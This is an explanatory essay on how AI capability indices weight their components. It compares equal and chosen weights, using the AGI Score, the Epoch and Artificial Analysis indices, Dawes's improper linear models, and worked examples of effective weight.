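# Weighting AI capability indices: equal averages, chosen weights and what each assumes about future systems

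## What a capability index is and what its weights do

An AI capability index combines an AI system's scores on several tests or abilities into a single number. Each test or ability is a component, and its share in the published formula is its nominal weight. Companies and research groups publish these indices to compare AI systems with each other, with people, or with systems from earlier years. The results depend on both the systems' performance and the weights, which a person or a statistical procedure has to supply.

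One reason to combine scores is that a single benchmark, or standard test of AI systems, reveals little once all the best systems score near its ceiling. Researchers then call the benchmark saturated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gathered scores for 39 language models on 14 benchmarks between 2019 and 2025 and could fill only 42% of the cells in his table. The older tests have few results for recent models, and the newer tests did not exist when the early models came out. Forecasters can't draw one line from 2019 to the present using any single test in that table, but they can with an index. An index also lets Epoch AI give the pace of the whole field as one figure, a rise of 14 points a year in the best score on its own index since September 2024.

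The other reason is that systems differ in what they are good at. A capability profile is the list of a system's component scores, and a profile with large gaps between strong and weak components is called uneven, or "jagged". If one system writes better code and another makes fewer factual errors, their profiles alone don't determine which is better overall.

The choice of weights used to matter less, because models' scores on different benchmarks rose and fell together, so any weights gave much the same ranking. On four benchmarks that Krakauer tracked over time, a single common dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The figure was 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. These groups contained only eight and four models respectively,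 so the drop is only a hint, as Krakauer warns. If the drop is real, the choice of weights now matters more.

### Four steps, and a rate of exchange

Building an index takes four steps: choosing the components, putting their scores on a common scale (normalisation), giving each a weight, and combining them with a formula (the aggregation rule). *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial language models, contains an example of each step.

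Choosing the components of an index also sets weights, since anything left out gets a weight of zero. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is mainly a text-based, English-language suite, and the company measures visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately. By contrast, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives seeing and hearing together a fifth of the total weight.

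Normalisation can change the result as much as a weight can. Most tests in the Artificial Analysis index yield a percentage, but AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects, yields an Elo rating, which comes from head-to-head comparisons and has no natural zero or maximum. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 200 Elo points therefore adds 0.1 to the normalised score. Since the test has a weight of 15%, this raises the index by 1.5 points on its scale of 0 to 100. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same gain would raise the index by 3 points, with the weight still at 15%.

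*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes another defensible scale, the percentage of a human sample that a system outperforms. On that scale, a small improvement in the raw test score counts for more where many people have similar scores than where few do.

The most common aggregation rule is the weighted arithmetic mean. With normalised scores x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the index is

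I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1.

If component 1 rises by one point and nothing else changes, the index rises by w₁. If component 2 also falls by w₁/w₂ points, the index stays the same, because the gain of w₁ equals the loss of w₂ × (w₁/w₂). The ratio of two weights therefore sets how many points of one ability make up for the loss of a point of another.

The Artificial Analysis index, for example, includes two scores from AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 open questions. Accuracy has a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination (made-up answers) has a weight of 5%, so a model that gains 5 points of accuracy while its hallucination rate rises by 10 points keeps the same index score. The index applies the same weights for someone who wants a model to suggest ideas, who might accept that trade, and for a hospital pharmacist, who presumably would not.

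In an arithmetic mean, the rate at which a gain in one ability offsets a loss in another is also the same at every level of performance, whether the weaker ability is at 80% or 5%. A high score on one component can therefore fully make up for a low score on another, which is called complete compensation. Other rules, such as the geometric mean, restrict compensation.

### Three indices in use

Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category has a weight of 25%, but the weights within categories are unequal. AA-Briefcase, which tests models on office projects, has 15%, and GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, has 5%, so one point on AA-Briefcase raises the index as much as three points on GDP.pdf. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that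 the index may not suit every use, but is confident that no other existing metric gives a more useful overall comparison of language models.

Epoch AI doesn't set the weights in the Epoch Capabilities Index by hand. It takes results from 41 benchmarks and infers how hard each benchmark is from the models that took several of them. It does this with item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of tests together. A model scores higher by doing well on the harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that this makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI anchors it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

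An index still depends on human judgement even when people don't choose its weights. Epoch AI decides which benchmarks to collect and assumes that one dimension is enough. It acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) fits four dimensions instead of one, which reveals a contrast that a single score can't show. Models have passed every group of humans in the comparison on the axis for scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still lead on the axis for fluid intelligence (roughly, solving unfamiliar problems). The dates when models passed human groups are imprecise, because the exact placing of those groups varied between runs of the statistical model.

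The AGI Score, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, instead measures how close a system is to a fixed goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and a system that meets this definition scores 100%. They divide these abilities into ten domains and give each a weight of 10% "to prioritize breadth".

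### Ten domains and two profiles

The ten domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed over a century of factor analysis, a technique that identifies groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The theory has three levels: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning or visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction or associative memory, at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a standard version with 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and form their ten domains from the rest. The AGI Score splits one broad ability, long-term storage and retrieval, into two domains, so long-term memory carries 20% of the total.

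Starting from an existing theory fixes the domains in advance, which prevents a system from passing on a favourable subset. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival definitions of AGI, credits the approach with this advantage and says evaluators must disclose their discretionary choices. For Hendrycks and colleagues, those choices include the 10% shares.

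They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). Each domain contributes at most 10 points to the total.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to comprehension and composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
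| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems by deduction, induction and planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent access to stored knowledge, without hallucination | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
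| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple cognitive tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The figures in the table already include the weights. GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning are a score of 70% multiplied by 0.10, so anyone who wants to try other weights first needs to multiply each entry by ten to recover the percentage score. The weights are equal across domains but not within them. Within reasoning, induction has 4 of the 10 points and planning has 1. Within visual processing, generating images and short videos has 3 points, three times as many as planning. The scores depend partly on the grader's judgement because the AGI Score is a set of task descriptions and not an automatic test, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that different people may arrive at different estimates.

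These results are from 2025, so they are useful for showing the arithmetic but a poor guide to what AI can do now. As of August 2026, the project page from Hendrycks and colleagues still listed totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models have improved a good deal since GPT-5. On the Epoch index, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126, GPT-5 at 150 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at 162.5. The gain in the ten months after GPT-5 was about half the gain in the two years and five months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

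GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no set of weights puts GPT-4 ahead. The weights do change the size of the gap, which is 30 points with equal weights, 70 with all the weight on reasoning, and zero with all the weight on long-term memory storage, where both models score zero. Three domains (memory storage, memory retrieval and speed) together hold 30% of the nominal weight but contributed nothing to the rise from 27 to 57. A component's effective weight, meaning how much it moves the index or the ranking, can be very different from its share in the formula.

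### What the total can hide

Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights "one of many possible configurations" and accept that other schemes could be reasonable. They supply the total for convenience and warn that it "could be misleading", because adding up the domains can hide a failure in one that the others depend on. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage. It would have a form of amnesia and be much less capable than its total suggests. They recommend that evaluators report each domain's score along with the total.

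Adding up the scores fits a little awkwardly with the AGI Score paper's comparison of a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. If the comparison is right, a simple sum is the wrong formula, because it lets strong parts fully make up for weak ones. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) likewise describes a system as arguably only as strong as its weakest link, but forecasts the total score. Khoja, a co-author of the AGI Score, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

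The forecast's high threshold limits how uneven a system's scores can be. With ten equally weighted domains, a system with a total above 95 has lost fewer than 5 points, so it must score above half marks in every domain. A system with a total of 90 could have scored zero in one domain, and many different sets of domain scores could produce a total of 57. The weights make no difference at exactly 0 or 100, provided every component has some weight. They can matter most between those extremes, where an index is most useful to a forecaster.

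How much this matters depends on what the score is used for. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes using a score to describe from using it to predict. As a description, GPT-5's 57% is sound if the grading and the addition are sound. Using it to predict how a system will do at some job requires separate evidence from cases outside the sample that went into the score, and the formula for a weighted mean does not provide that evidence.

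An evaluator can avoid weighting faculties against each other by publishing a profile without an overall score. Burnell and colleagues propose an evaluation that produces a "cognitive profile" across ten faculties. These differ from the AGI Score's ten and include attention, metacognition and social cognition. Checking whether a system beats the median adult in all ten requires no weights between faculties. But each faculty covers many tasks, and the evaluator must first combine the results on those tasks into one score per faculty. Burnell and colleagues suggest simply aggregating them or fitting an item response model. The weighting problem therefore remains within each faculty, and it returns between faculties when a reader has to choose between two systems that are each stronger in some of them. An evaluator who must produce a single number, but has no weights that critics would accept,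 may be tempted to give every component the same share and avoid judging their importance. This raises the question of whether it is more honest to choose no weights when they are in dispute.

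## The case for an unweighted average

One argument for equal weights is about honesty, since readers have to take less on trust when an average is unweighted. The other is statistical. Psychologists found in the 1970s that equal weights often predict an outcome about as well as weights fitted to data, and sometimes better.

### The honesty argument

Few index designers could produce evidence that one point of reasoning is worth four points of speed, and with equal weights they don't have to claim to know such a ratio. The United Nations Development Programme makes the stronger claim that the three dimensions of its Human Development Index, to which it gives the same weight, are equally important.

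Wong, Das and Dhami (2026) also had no measured outcome to which they could fit weights in *The Token Efficiency Index*. Their index scores how efficiently 39 organisations use AI models, not how capable the models are. They work for Yasu, a company with a dashboard for AI costs. They began with an equal average of three metrics and used it as a reference point for more elaborate methods. They argue that a more complicated scheme is hard to justify if it ranks organisations almost as the plain average does, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants unequal weights.

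Equal weights also leave an author less to adjust once the results are in. If an index has ten domains and each weight must be a multiple of 5%, with a minimum of 5%, there are 92,378 possible sets of weights. An author who has already seen the scores may try a few of these in good faith and keep the one that looks sensible, which will probably be one that ranks familiar systems where people expect them. With equal weights, there is only one option once the list of domains is fixed. Publishing unequal weights before any scores come in would give much of the same protection, so this objection applies more to weights chosen late than to unequal weights in general.

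The same freedom lets a less scrupulous author favour a particular system. GPT-5's AGI Score is 57 with equal weights, but it ranges from 28.5 to 78.5 under those 92,378 schemes. The minimum shares use up half the weight, and the author can put the other half on long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero, or on mathematics, where it got full marks. Wong and colleagues' main method, "benefit of the doubt", gives each organisation the weights that suit it best, provided that no organisation would score above 1 under those weights. Seven of the 39 organisations got a perfect score, several of them because nearly all their weight went to a single metric. They report this openly and treat it as a drawback. A company that picked weights to suit its own product could get a similar result without telling anyone. Equal weights would prevent this, although the company could still choose which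 tests to include.

Finally, anyone with the component scores can easily check an unweighted average. Published unequal weights, such as those of Artificial Analysis, are just as easy to apply, but a reader who wants to know why one test gets 15% and another 5% has to ask the company. Checking an expert panel's weights requires knowing who was on the panel and what they were asked, and checking fitted weights requires the original data and code.

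An index could have all these advantages and still be a poor guide to anything. The statistical argument is about accuracy.

### Dawes's comparisons

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, studied how well people and formulas predict outcomes such as students' grades. Earlier studies had found that formulas usually predicted better than experienced clinicians who had the same information. The formulas' weights came from regression, which finds the weights that best fit past cases with known outcomes. Dawes called a formula with such weights a proper linear model. An improper one gets its weights another way, such as by intuition, by chance, or by making them all equal.

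Psychologists had also noticed that a formula built to imitate a judge tended to predict better than the judge. Dawes at first argued that this was because the formula kept the judge's sound principles and removed the effects of boredom, fatigue and headaches. He retracted this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing "I was wrong", after a research assistant had tried random weights. For each predictor, the assistant drew a number from a bell curve, ignored its sign and used it as the weight. Human knowledge supplied only the direction, for example that higher test scores point to higher grades. Dawes and his assistant built 10,000 of these formulas for each dataset. On average, the random formulas predicted about as well as the formulas that imitated judges, and equal weights did better still.

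Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the comparisons in 1974, and Dawes presented them again in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Each figure below is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
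|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' diagnosis: neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon faculty's later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

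The two Illinois rows cover the same 90 students and differ only in who judged them, so the table has four sets of outcomes, not five. The faculty ratings covered 111 Oregon students and were predicted from an entrance examination score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The judges' figure of 0.19 in that row is for the university's own admissions committee, whose ratings were usable for only 23 of the students.

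Equal weights beat the formula that imitated the judges in every row. This is the closest these data come to comparing equal weights with expert ones, and it should worry anyone who plans to take an index's weights from a panel. Regression did better than the experts. For the psychiatric patients, it reached a correlation of 0.46 on new cases, against 0.34 for equal weights. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation explained, which was 21% for regression and 12% for equal weights. That dataset had 861 patients and 11 predictors, or about 78 patients for each weight the regression had to estimate. The Illinois data had nine students for each weight, and there equal weights did slightly better.

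Dawes thought that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In one study he cites, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. The severity ratings didn't predict how long patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did.

His best-known formula subtracts a couple's rate of arguments from their rate of lovemaking. Of 30 happily married couples, only two argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, cautions that researchers should ask about happiness before the counting starts, since counting can cause a crisis. The skill is in choosing the two components and knowing which one counts against a marriage. If capability indices are similar,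 their developers should spend more effort choosing tests than tuning weights.

### Why the exact weights often matter little

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose that an index has k components, that each is standardised (rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across systems), and that every pair of components has the same correlation, r. The weights w₁ to wₖ add up to 1. In the variance of the index, each component contributes its squared weight, and each pair contributes twice the product of its two weights, multiplied by r. Since the squares and the doubled products together add up to 1, the variance is

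r + (1 − r) × Σwᵢ²

where Σwᵢ² is the sum of the squared weights. With equal weights this sum is 1/k, so the variance of the unweighted average is r + (1 − r)/k. Every component has that same covariance with the unweighted average. Because the weights add up to 1, the weighted index has it too. Dividing this covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the two indices:

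correlation = √( [r + (1 − r)/k] ÷ [r + (1 − r) × Σwᵢ²] )

Suppose an index has four components, one with a weight of 0.7 and the others with 0.1 each, so that the squared weights sum to 0.52. If r is 0.9, the index's correlation with the unweighted average is √(0.925/0.952), or about 0.99, so the index hardly changes even though one component has seven times the weight of any other. If r is 0, the correlation is √(0.25/0.52), or about 0.69. The table also gives results for a milder set of weights.

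| Correlation between components (r) | Weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | Weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

How much the weights matter depends on how strongly the components correlate and how uneven the weights are. Slightly unequal weights make little difference to the overall pattern, even when the components are unrelated. Extreme weights are safe to ignore only while abilities rise and fall together.

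Wainer (1976) went much further in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind*, writing that prediction calls for unequal weights only in "a very rare situation". He bases this on the article's central theorem, which is about predictors that don't correlate with each other. For a single standardised predictor, using the wrong weight loses a share of the outcome's variance equal to the square of the error, so using 0.8 when the right weight is 0.9 loses 0.1², or 1%. Wainer then supposes that the right weights of k predictors are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, replaces them all with 0.5, and arrives at an expected loss of less than k/96.

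Wainer's integral leaves out the density of the distribution, so it gives 1/96 as the average squared error for a weight spread evenly over that interval. The correct value is 1/48, which makes the expected loss twice what he states. The theorem's premises have a more serious fault. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, notes that Laughlin had published a correction to the theorem in 1978, and then proves that its assumptions can hold only for three predictors or fewer. When predictors are uncorrelated and standardised, their squared weights add up to the share of the outcome's variance that they explain, which can't exceed 100%. Four weights of 0.5 would already explain all of the variance, and four weights that vary around 0.5 would have to explain more than that on average. With three predictors, the corrected loss is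 3/48, or about 6% of the outcome's variance. That loss is small, but the result doesn't apply to an index with nine or ten components.

Rozeboom agrees that equal weights often do nearly as well as the best ones, and he gives a better account of when. In his general formula, the squared correlation between a weighted index and an unweighted one is roughly

1 ÷ [1 + v² × (1 − α)]

Here v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average, and α is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the components vary together. Alpha rises with both the number of components and their average correlation, so the choice of weights can matter as little for a long list of moderately related tests as for a short list of closely related ones. When all the components correlate equally, this expression is the square of the formula above.

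But the figure is only what one should expect from weights picked at random. If components fall into clusters, how closely an index tracks the unweighted average depends heavily on which components get the large weights. Suppose two coding tests correlate at 0.9 with each other, two knowledge tests do the same, and any coding test correlates at 0.3 with any knowledge test. An index with weights of 0.4 on one test of each kind and 0.1 on the other two correlates at 0.99 with the unweighted average. If both weights of 0.4 go to the coding tests, the correlation falls to 0.92, because the same weights now shift the balance between two kinds of ability instead of between two similar tests of the same ability.

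### The cost of estimating weights

The formulas explain why equal weights lose little accuracy. Equal weights sometimes predict better than regression because a regression has to learn its weights from a sample. It fits some of the sample's accidents along with its real patterns, and a few extreme cases can change the weights a lot, which makes it less accurate on new cases. Wainer points out that equal weights avoid both problems because they don't come from the data. Dawes puts the break-even point at 15 to 20 observations per predictor, citing simulations by several researchers. By this rule, fitting weights to the nine evaluations in the Artificial Analysis index would take 135 to 180 systems, each with a measured outcome. The ten domains of the AGI Score would need 150 to 200 systems, and Hendrycks and colleagues scored two.

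Economists found the same effect when they combined forecasts. If several forecasters predict next year's inflation, a statistician can use their past errors to calculate the combination that should have the smallest error. In practice a simple average often does better, a result economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Clemen (1989), in *Combining Forecasts*, reviewed about two hundred studies and found that simple averages repeatedly did well against more sophisticated methods. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the result to errors in estimating the weights.

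Suppose two forecasts are unbiased, their errors are unrelated, and the best combination gives a weight of 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to the second. Any other weight on the first forecast adds to the expected squared error in proportion to the square of its distance from 0.6. A simple average uses 0.5, so it is always off by 0.1. An estimated weight is right on average but varies from sample to sample, with a variance of about 0.24 divided by the number of past forecasts. With 24 past forecasts, that variance is 0.01, the same as 0.1², and the two methods do equally well. With fewer, the simple average does better. If the best weights are 0.55 and 0.45, estimating them takes about 100 past forecasts to do better than a simple average. Equal weights are therefore hard to beat when the best weights are close to equal and records are short. For many economic series, a hundred comparable forecasts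 would take decades to collect.

With a longer record of data, estimated weights should eventually do better than equal ones, but researchers disagree about how much. Wainer reports that Einhorn and Hogarth, who also recommend equal weights in many situations, would drop them when a large sample shows that the true weights differ. Wainer would usually keep them even then, because he thinks the loss is too small to matter. Dawes's results for psychiatric patients are evidence against Wainer's view.

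### From predicting an outcome to building an index

All these results are about predicting something that a researcher can later observe, such as a grade, a diagnosis or an inflation rate. A capability index usually has no such outcome, so nobody can check which weights came closest to a system's "true overall capability". Averaging forecasts also cancels out some of their errors because they all estimate the same number, which is not true of the scores in most indices. A low score for memory and a high score for mathematics are two noisy measurements of the same quantity only if a single underlying ability drives both.

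Dawes did consider cases without a measurable outcome. A graduate school wants to admit people who will flourish in their profession, but it has no precise definition of flourishing and would have to wait at least 20 years to measure it. He still recommends adding up sensible indicators, as an alternative to an admissions committee's unaided impression. His argument supports combining benchmark scores with a formula rather than forming an overall impression of them, but that formula could also have carefully argued unequal weights.

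The correlation formula carries over better because it doesn't require an outcome measure, but it offers only limited support for equal weights. When components correlate strongly, an unweighted average is nearly the same as any other reasonable average, so it can't be much more or less accurate, and its author might as well choose it for its honesty. The choice of weights matters more when components don't correlate strongly, but the formula then gives no reason to think that equal weights are right.

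Wainer's advice to add up the predictors assumes that they correlate positively, but the components of an index may correlate negatively. In the token index, the share of text that an organisation reuses from a model's cache correlates at −0.41 with how well the organisation avoids expensive models, and at −0.30 with how often it reads each stored piece of text. If Wong and colleagues standardised these three metrics and gave cache reuse 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, the result would correlate at only about 0.67 with an equal average.

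The case for equal weights also assumes that the scores are standardised. Dawes calls it "nonsensical" to add an examination score out of 800 to a grade average out of 4 without first putting them on a common scale, which in his studies meant giving them equal standard deviations. Many capability indices average percentages instead. If models' scores range from 10% to 90% on one test and from 70% to 80% on another, the first test will largely determine the ranking, even with equal nominal weights. The evidence from the 1970s therefore supports averaging standardised scores, which is somewhat different from what most people mean by an unweighted average.

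A high correlation between two indices describes all the systems together, but readers often care about the top two or three. With the earlier weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and r at 0.9, the weighted index has a correlation of about 0.99 with the unweighted average. If scores follow a bell curve, it will still reverse the order of two systems about one time in three when they are a tenth of a standard deviation apart on the unweighted average, and about one time in 50 when they are half a standard deviation apart. Critics of Dawes made a related complaint, that a correlation ignores how serious particular mistakes are. He replied that most social choices are about picking the better options from a set, and that a correlation reflects rank order well. His answer is fair for a university that admits dozens of students, but weak for a buyer choosing a single system or a headline about which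 company is ahead.

The example in Dawes's article closest to a disputed capability index is about ammunition. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard handgun bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked policymakers which qualities mattered, and they named three: the power to stop someone from firing back, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these qualities. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The top-scoring bullet stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to cause injury. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

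Equal weights helped to settle a public argument in this case, as the honesty argument would predict, but they had less to do with the quality of the choice. The new bullet was better than the standard one on both stopping power and injury, so any positive weights would have put it ahead, just as any weights put GPT-5 at or above GPT-4. Only eight bullets were serious candidates, because each of the rest was matched or beaten by another bullet on both stopping power and harm, and the weights only determined which of the eight was chosen. The experts' ratings for injury and for risk to bystanders were also almost perfectly correlated, so when Hammond and Adelman gave each of the three qualities a third of the weight, they in effect gave two thirds to avoiding harm and one third to stopping power.

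## Why equal weighting is itself an assumption

The Denver policymakers gave avoiding harm twice the weight of stopping power because of how they had drawn up their list, not because they had decided that avoiding harm mattered twice as much. An author who uses equal weights still judges how much each ability matters, but does so while writing the list and choosing the scales, where readers are less likely to notice the judgment.

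For AI, Reynolds (2025) makes this objection most directly in *From Checklists to Clusters*, a response to the AGI Score. He writes that equal weighting "isn't neutral – it's a strong claim that all abilities matter equally". In his example, one system scores 90% for speed and 0% for long-term memory storage, while another scores 90% for knowledge and 0% for speed. Each pair of scores adds 9 points to the total. Reynolds argues that the two failures aren't alike, because a slow system can still learn and reason if it has time, but a system that retains nothing can't build on experience, however fast it is.

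Part of this complaint is about adding scores at all, since a system with no memory storage could still reach 80 if storage had 20% of the weight. The rest is about how much a gain in one ability should offset a loss in another. Equal weights set that exchange rate even if their author means them only as a convention. If a company's next model gains 20 percentage points in speed and loses 10 in reasoning, its AGI Score rises by one point, and anyone who reports this as progress has accepted the rate.

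Authors also have different grounds for equal weights. The United Nations Development Programme says its three dimensions are equally important, a claim critics can dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues want to reward breadth, a purpose that nine or twelve domains would serve as well as ten. The honesty argument is that nobody knows the right weights, so nobody has grounds for favouring one component. This is an old argument in probability theory, with a long-known problem.

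### Indifference depends on how the list is divided

The principle of indifference holds that if someone has no reason to think one possibility more likely than another, they should give them equal probabilities. It can be carried over to weights. Suppose an author doesn't know the right weights, w₁ to wₙ, and has no more reason to expect a high weight for one component than for any other. The expected weight must then be the same for every component, and because the weights add up to 1, it must be 1/n. The expected value of the index is

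E(I) = E(w₁)x₁ + … + E(wₙ)xₙ = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n

which is the unweighted average. For someone who is equally ignorant about every item on the list, equal weighting is therefore the right calculation. The result still depends on what the items are.

John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), showed its fault with an example. Someone who knows nothing about the sizes of countries has to guess where a man lives. They have no reason to prefer Great Britain or Ireland to France, so by the principle all three are equally likely. But they also have no reason to prefer the British Isles to France, so those two should be equally likely as well. The first answer makes the British Isles twice as likely as France only because it lists the two islands separately.

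Keynes's remedy was to apply the principle of indifference only to possibilities that can't be split into further possibilities of the same kind. This works for a die, whose physical symmetry is a positive reason to treat its six faces alike. Abilities don't seem to have a smallest unit, since a test designer can divide even the narrow abilities of CHC theory. Equal weights at the narrow level would give a broad ability more weight simply because psychologists had identified more narrow abilities within it.

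### Nine domains instead of ten

The AGI Score divides long-term memory into two domains, where CHC theory has one broad ability. Reynolds points out that this division is based on how memory works rather than on how people's test scores group together. If the two domains were merged into one, scored at their average, and the resulting nine domains were weighted equally, long-term memory's share would fall from 20% to 11%.

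GPT-5 scored 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval, so its merged score is 20%. Its nine domain scores then add up to 550, and its total rises from 57 to 61.1. GPT-4 also scored 0% and 40%, and its total rises from 27 to 27.8. In general, if n domains have an average of m and an author merges two of them whose own average is s, the total changes by

(m − s) ÷ (n − 1)

Merging two weak domains raises GPT-5's average by (57 − 20)/9, or 4.1 points, and GPT-4's by (27 − 20)/9, or 0.8. GPT-5 gains more because its other scores are higher.

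Someone could instead group the ten domains into four families: learned knowledge (general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics), thinking and memory, perception, and speed. Or they might make each of the five subject areas within general knowledge a separate domain, arguing that science and history differ at least as much as storing a memory and retrieving it. The table gives the totals for each division, assuming that the five subject areas would average the knowledge domain's current score.

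| Equal weights over | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten domains, as published | 27 | 57 | 30 |
| Nine domains, with long-term memory merged | 28 | 61 | 33 |
| Four families | 26 | 54 | 27 |
| Fourteen domains, with general knowledge split into five | 42 | 66 | 24 |

All four rows are unweighted averages based on the same test results. GPT-4's total is about 50% higher in the last row than in the second because general knowledge, its best domain, has 36% of the weight in the last row. GPT-5 necessarily scores higher in every row, but the measured progress between the two models ranges from 24 to 33 points.

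Nesting the weights prevents some accidental changes. If an author divides the weight equally among broad domains and then divides each domain's share among its tests, adding a second mathematics test doesn't increase the weight of mathematics. The AGI Score and the Artificial Analysis index both have this kind of structure. Someone still has to choose the top-level division, and the differences in the table come from that choice.

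### Unequal spreads under equal weights

Even with an agreed list, equal nominal weights don't give components equal influence. Suppose an index gives 50% each to two tests whose scores are uncorrelated. Across the systems, one test has a standard deviation of 20 points and the other has one of 5. The variance of the index is

0.5² × 20² + 0.5² × 5² = 100 + 6.25 = 106.25

so the widely spread test contributes 94% of the variance and the other contributes 6%. To make the contributions equal, the author would have to give the first test 20% of the weight and the second 80%. A saturated test is the extreme case. If every system scores between 96% and 99%, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, the test's contribution falls to about a quarter of 1%. It raises every total by nearly the same amount and does almost nothing to the ranking.

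Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?*, proposed a general measure of effective weight. Their question is how much of the index's variance would disappear, on average, if one could hold a single component fixed:

Sᵢ = Var[ E(I | xᵢ) ] ÷ Var(I)

To calculate Sᵢ, an analyst averages the index over systems with the same score on component i, takes the variance of those averages across scores, and divides it by the variance of the whole index. If the component and the index are linearly related, Sᵢ is the square of their correlation. Paruolo and colleagues fitted a flexible curve so that the measure would also work for nonlinear relationships. They compared the ratios between Sᵢ values with the ratios between the published weights and found that the two differed considerably in several well-known indices, including university rankings.

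For the two uncorrelated tests above, the measure gives 0.94 and 0.06, the same as their shares of variance. If the tests correlate at 0.5, it gives 0.96 and 0.43. The second test looks more influential because its scores now rise and fall with the first test's. The values no longer add to 1 because the tests share some variation.

Correlation can make tests' effective weights differ widely even when every test has the same spread. Suppose an index gives a weight of 25% to each of four standardised tests: three coding tests that correlate at 0.9 with each other, and a memory test that is unrelated to them. The effective weight is 0.83 for each coding test and 0.11 for the memory test, so the index mostly measures coding. This is the same problem as dividing the list, except that here the near-duplicates are visible in the data.

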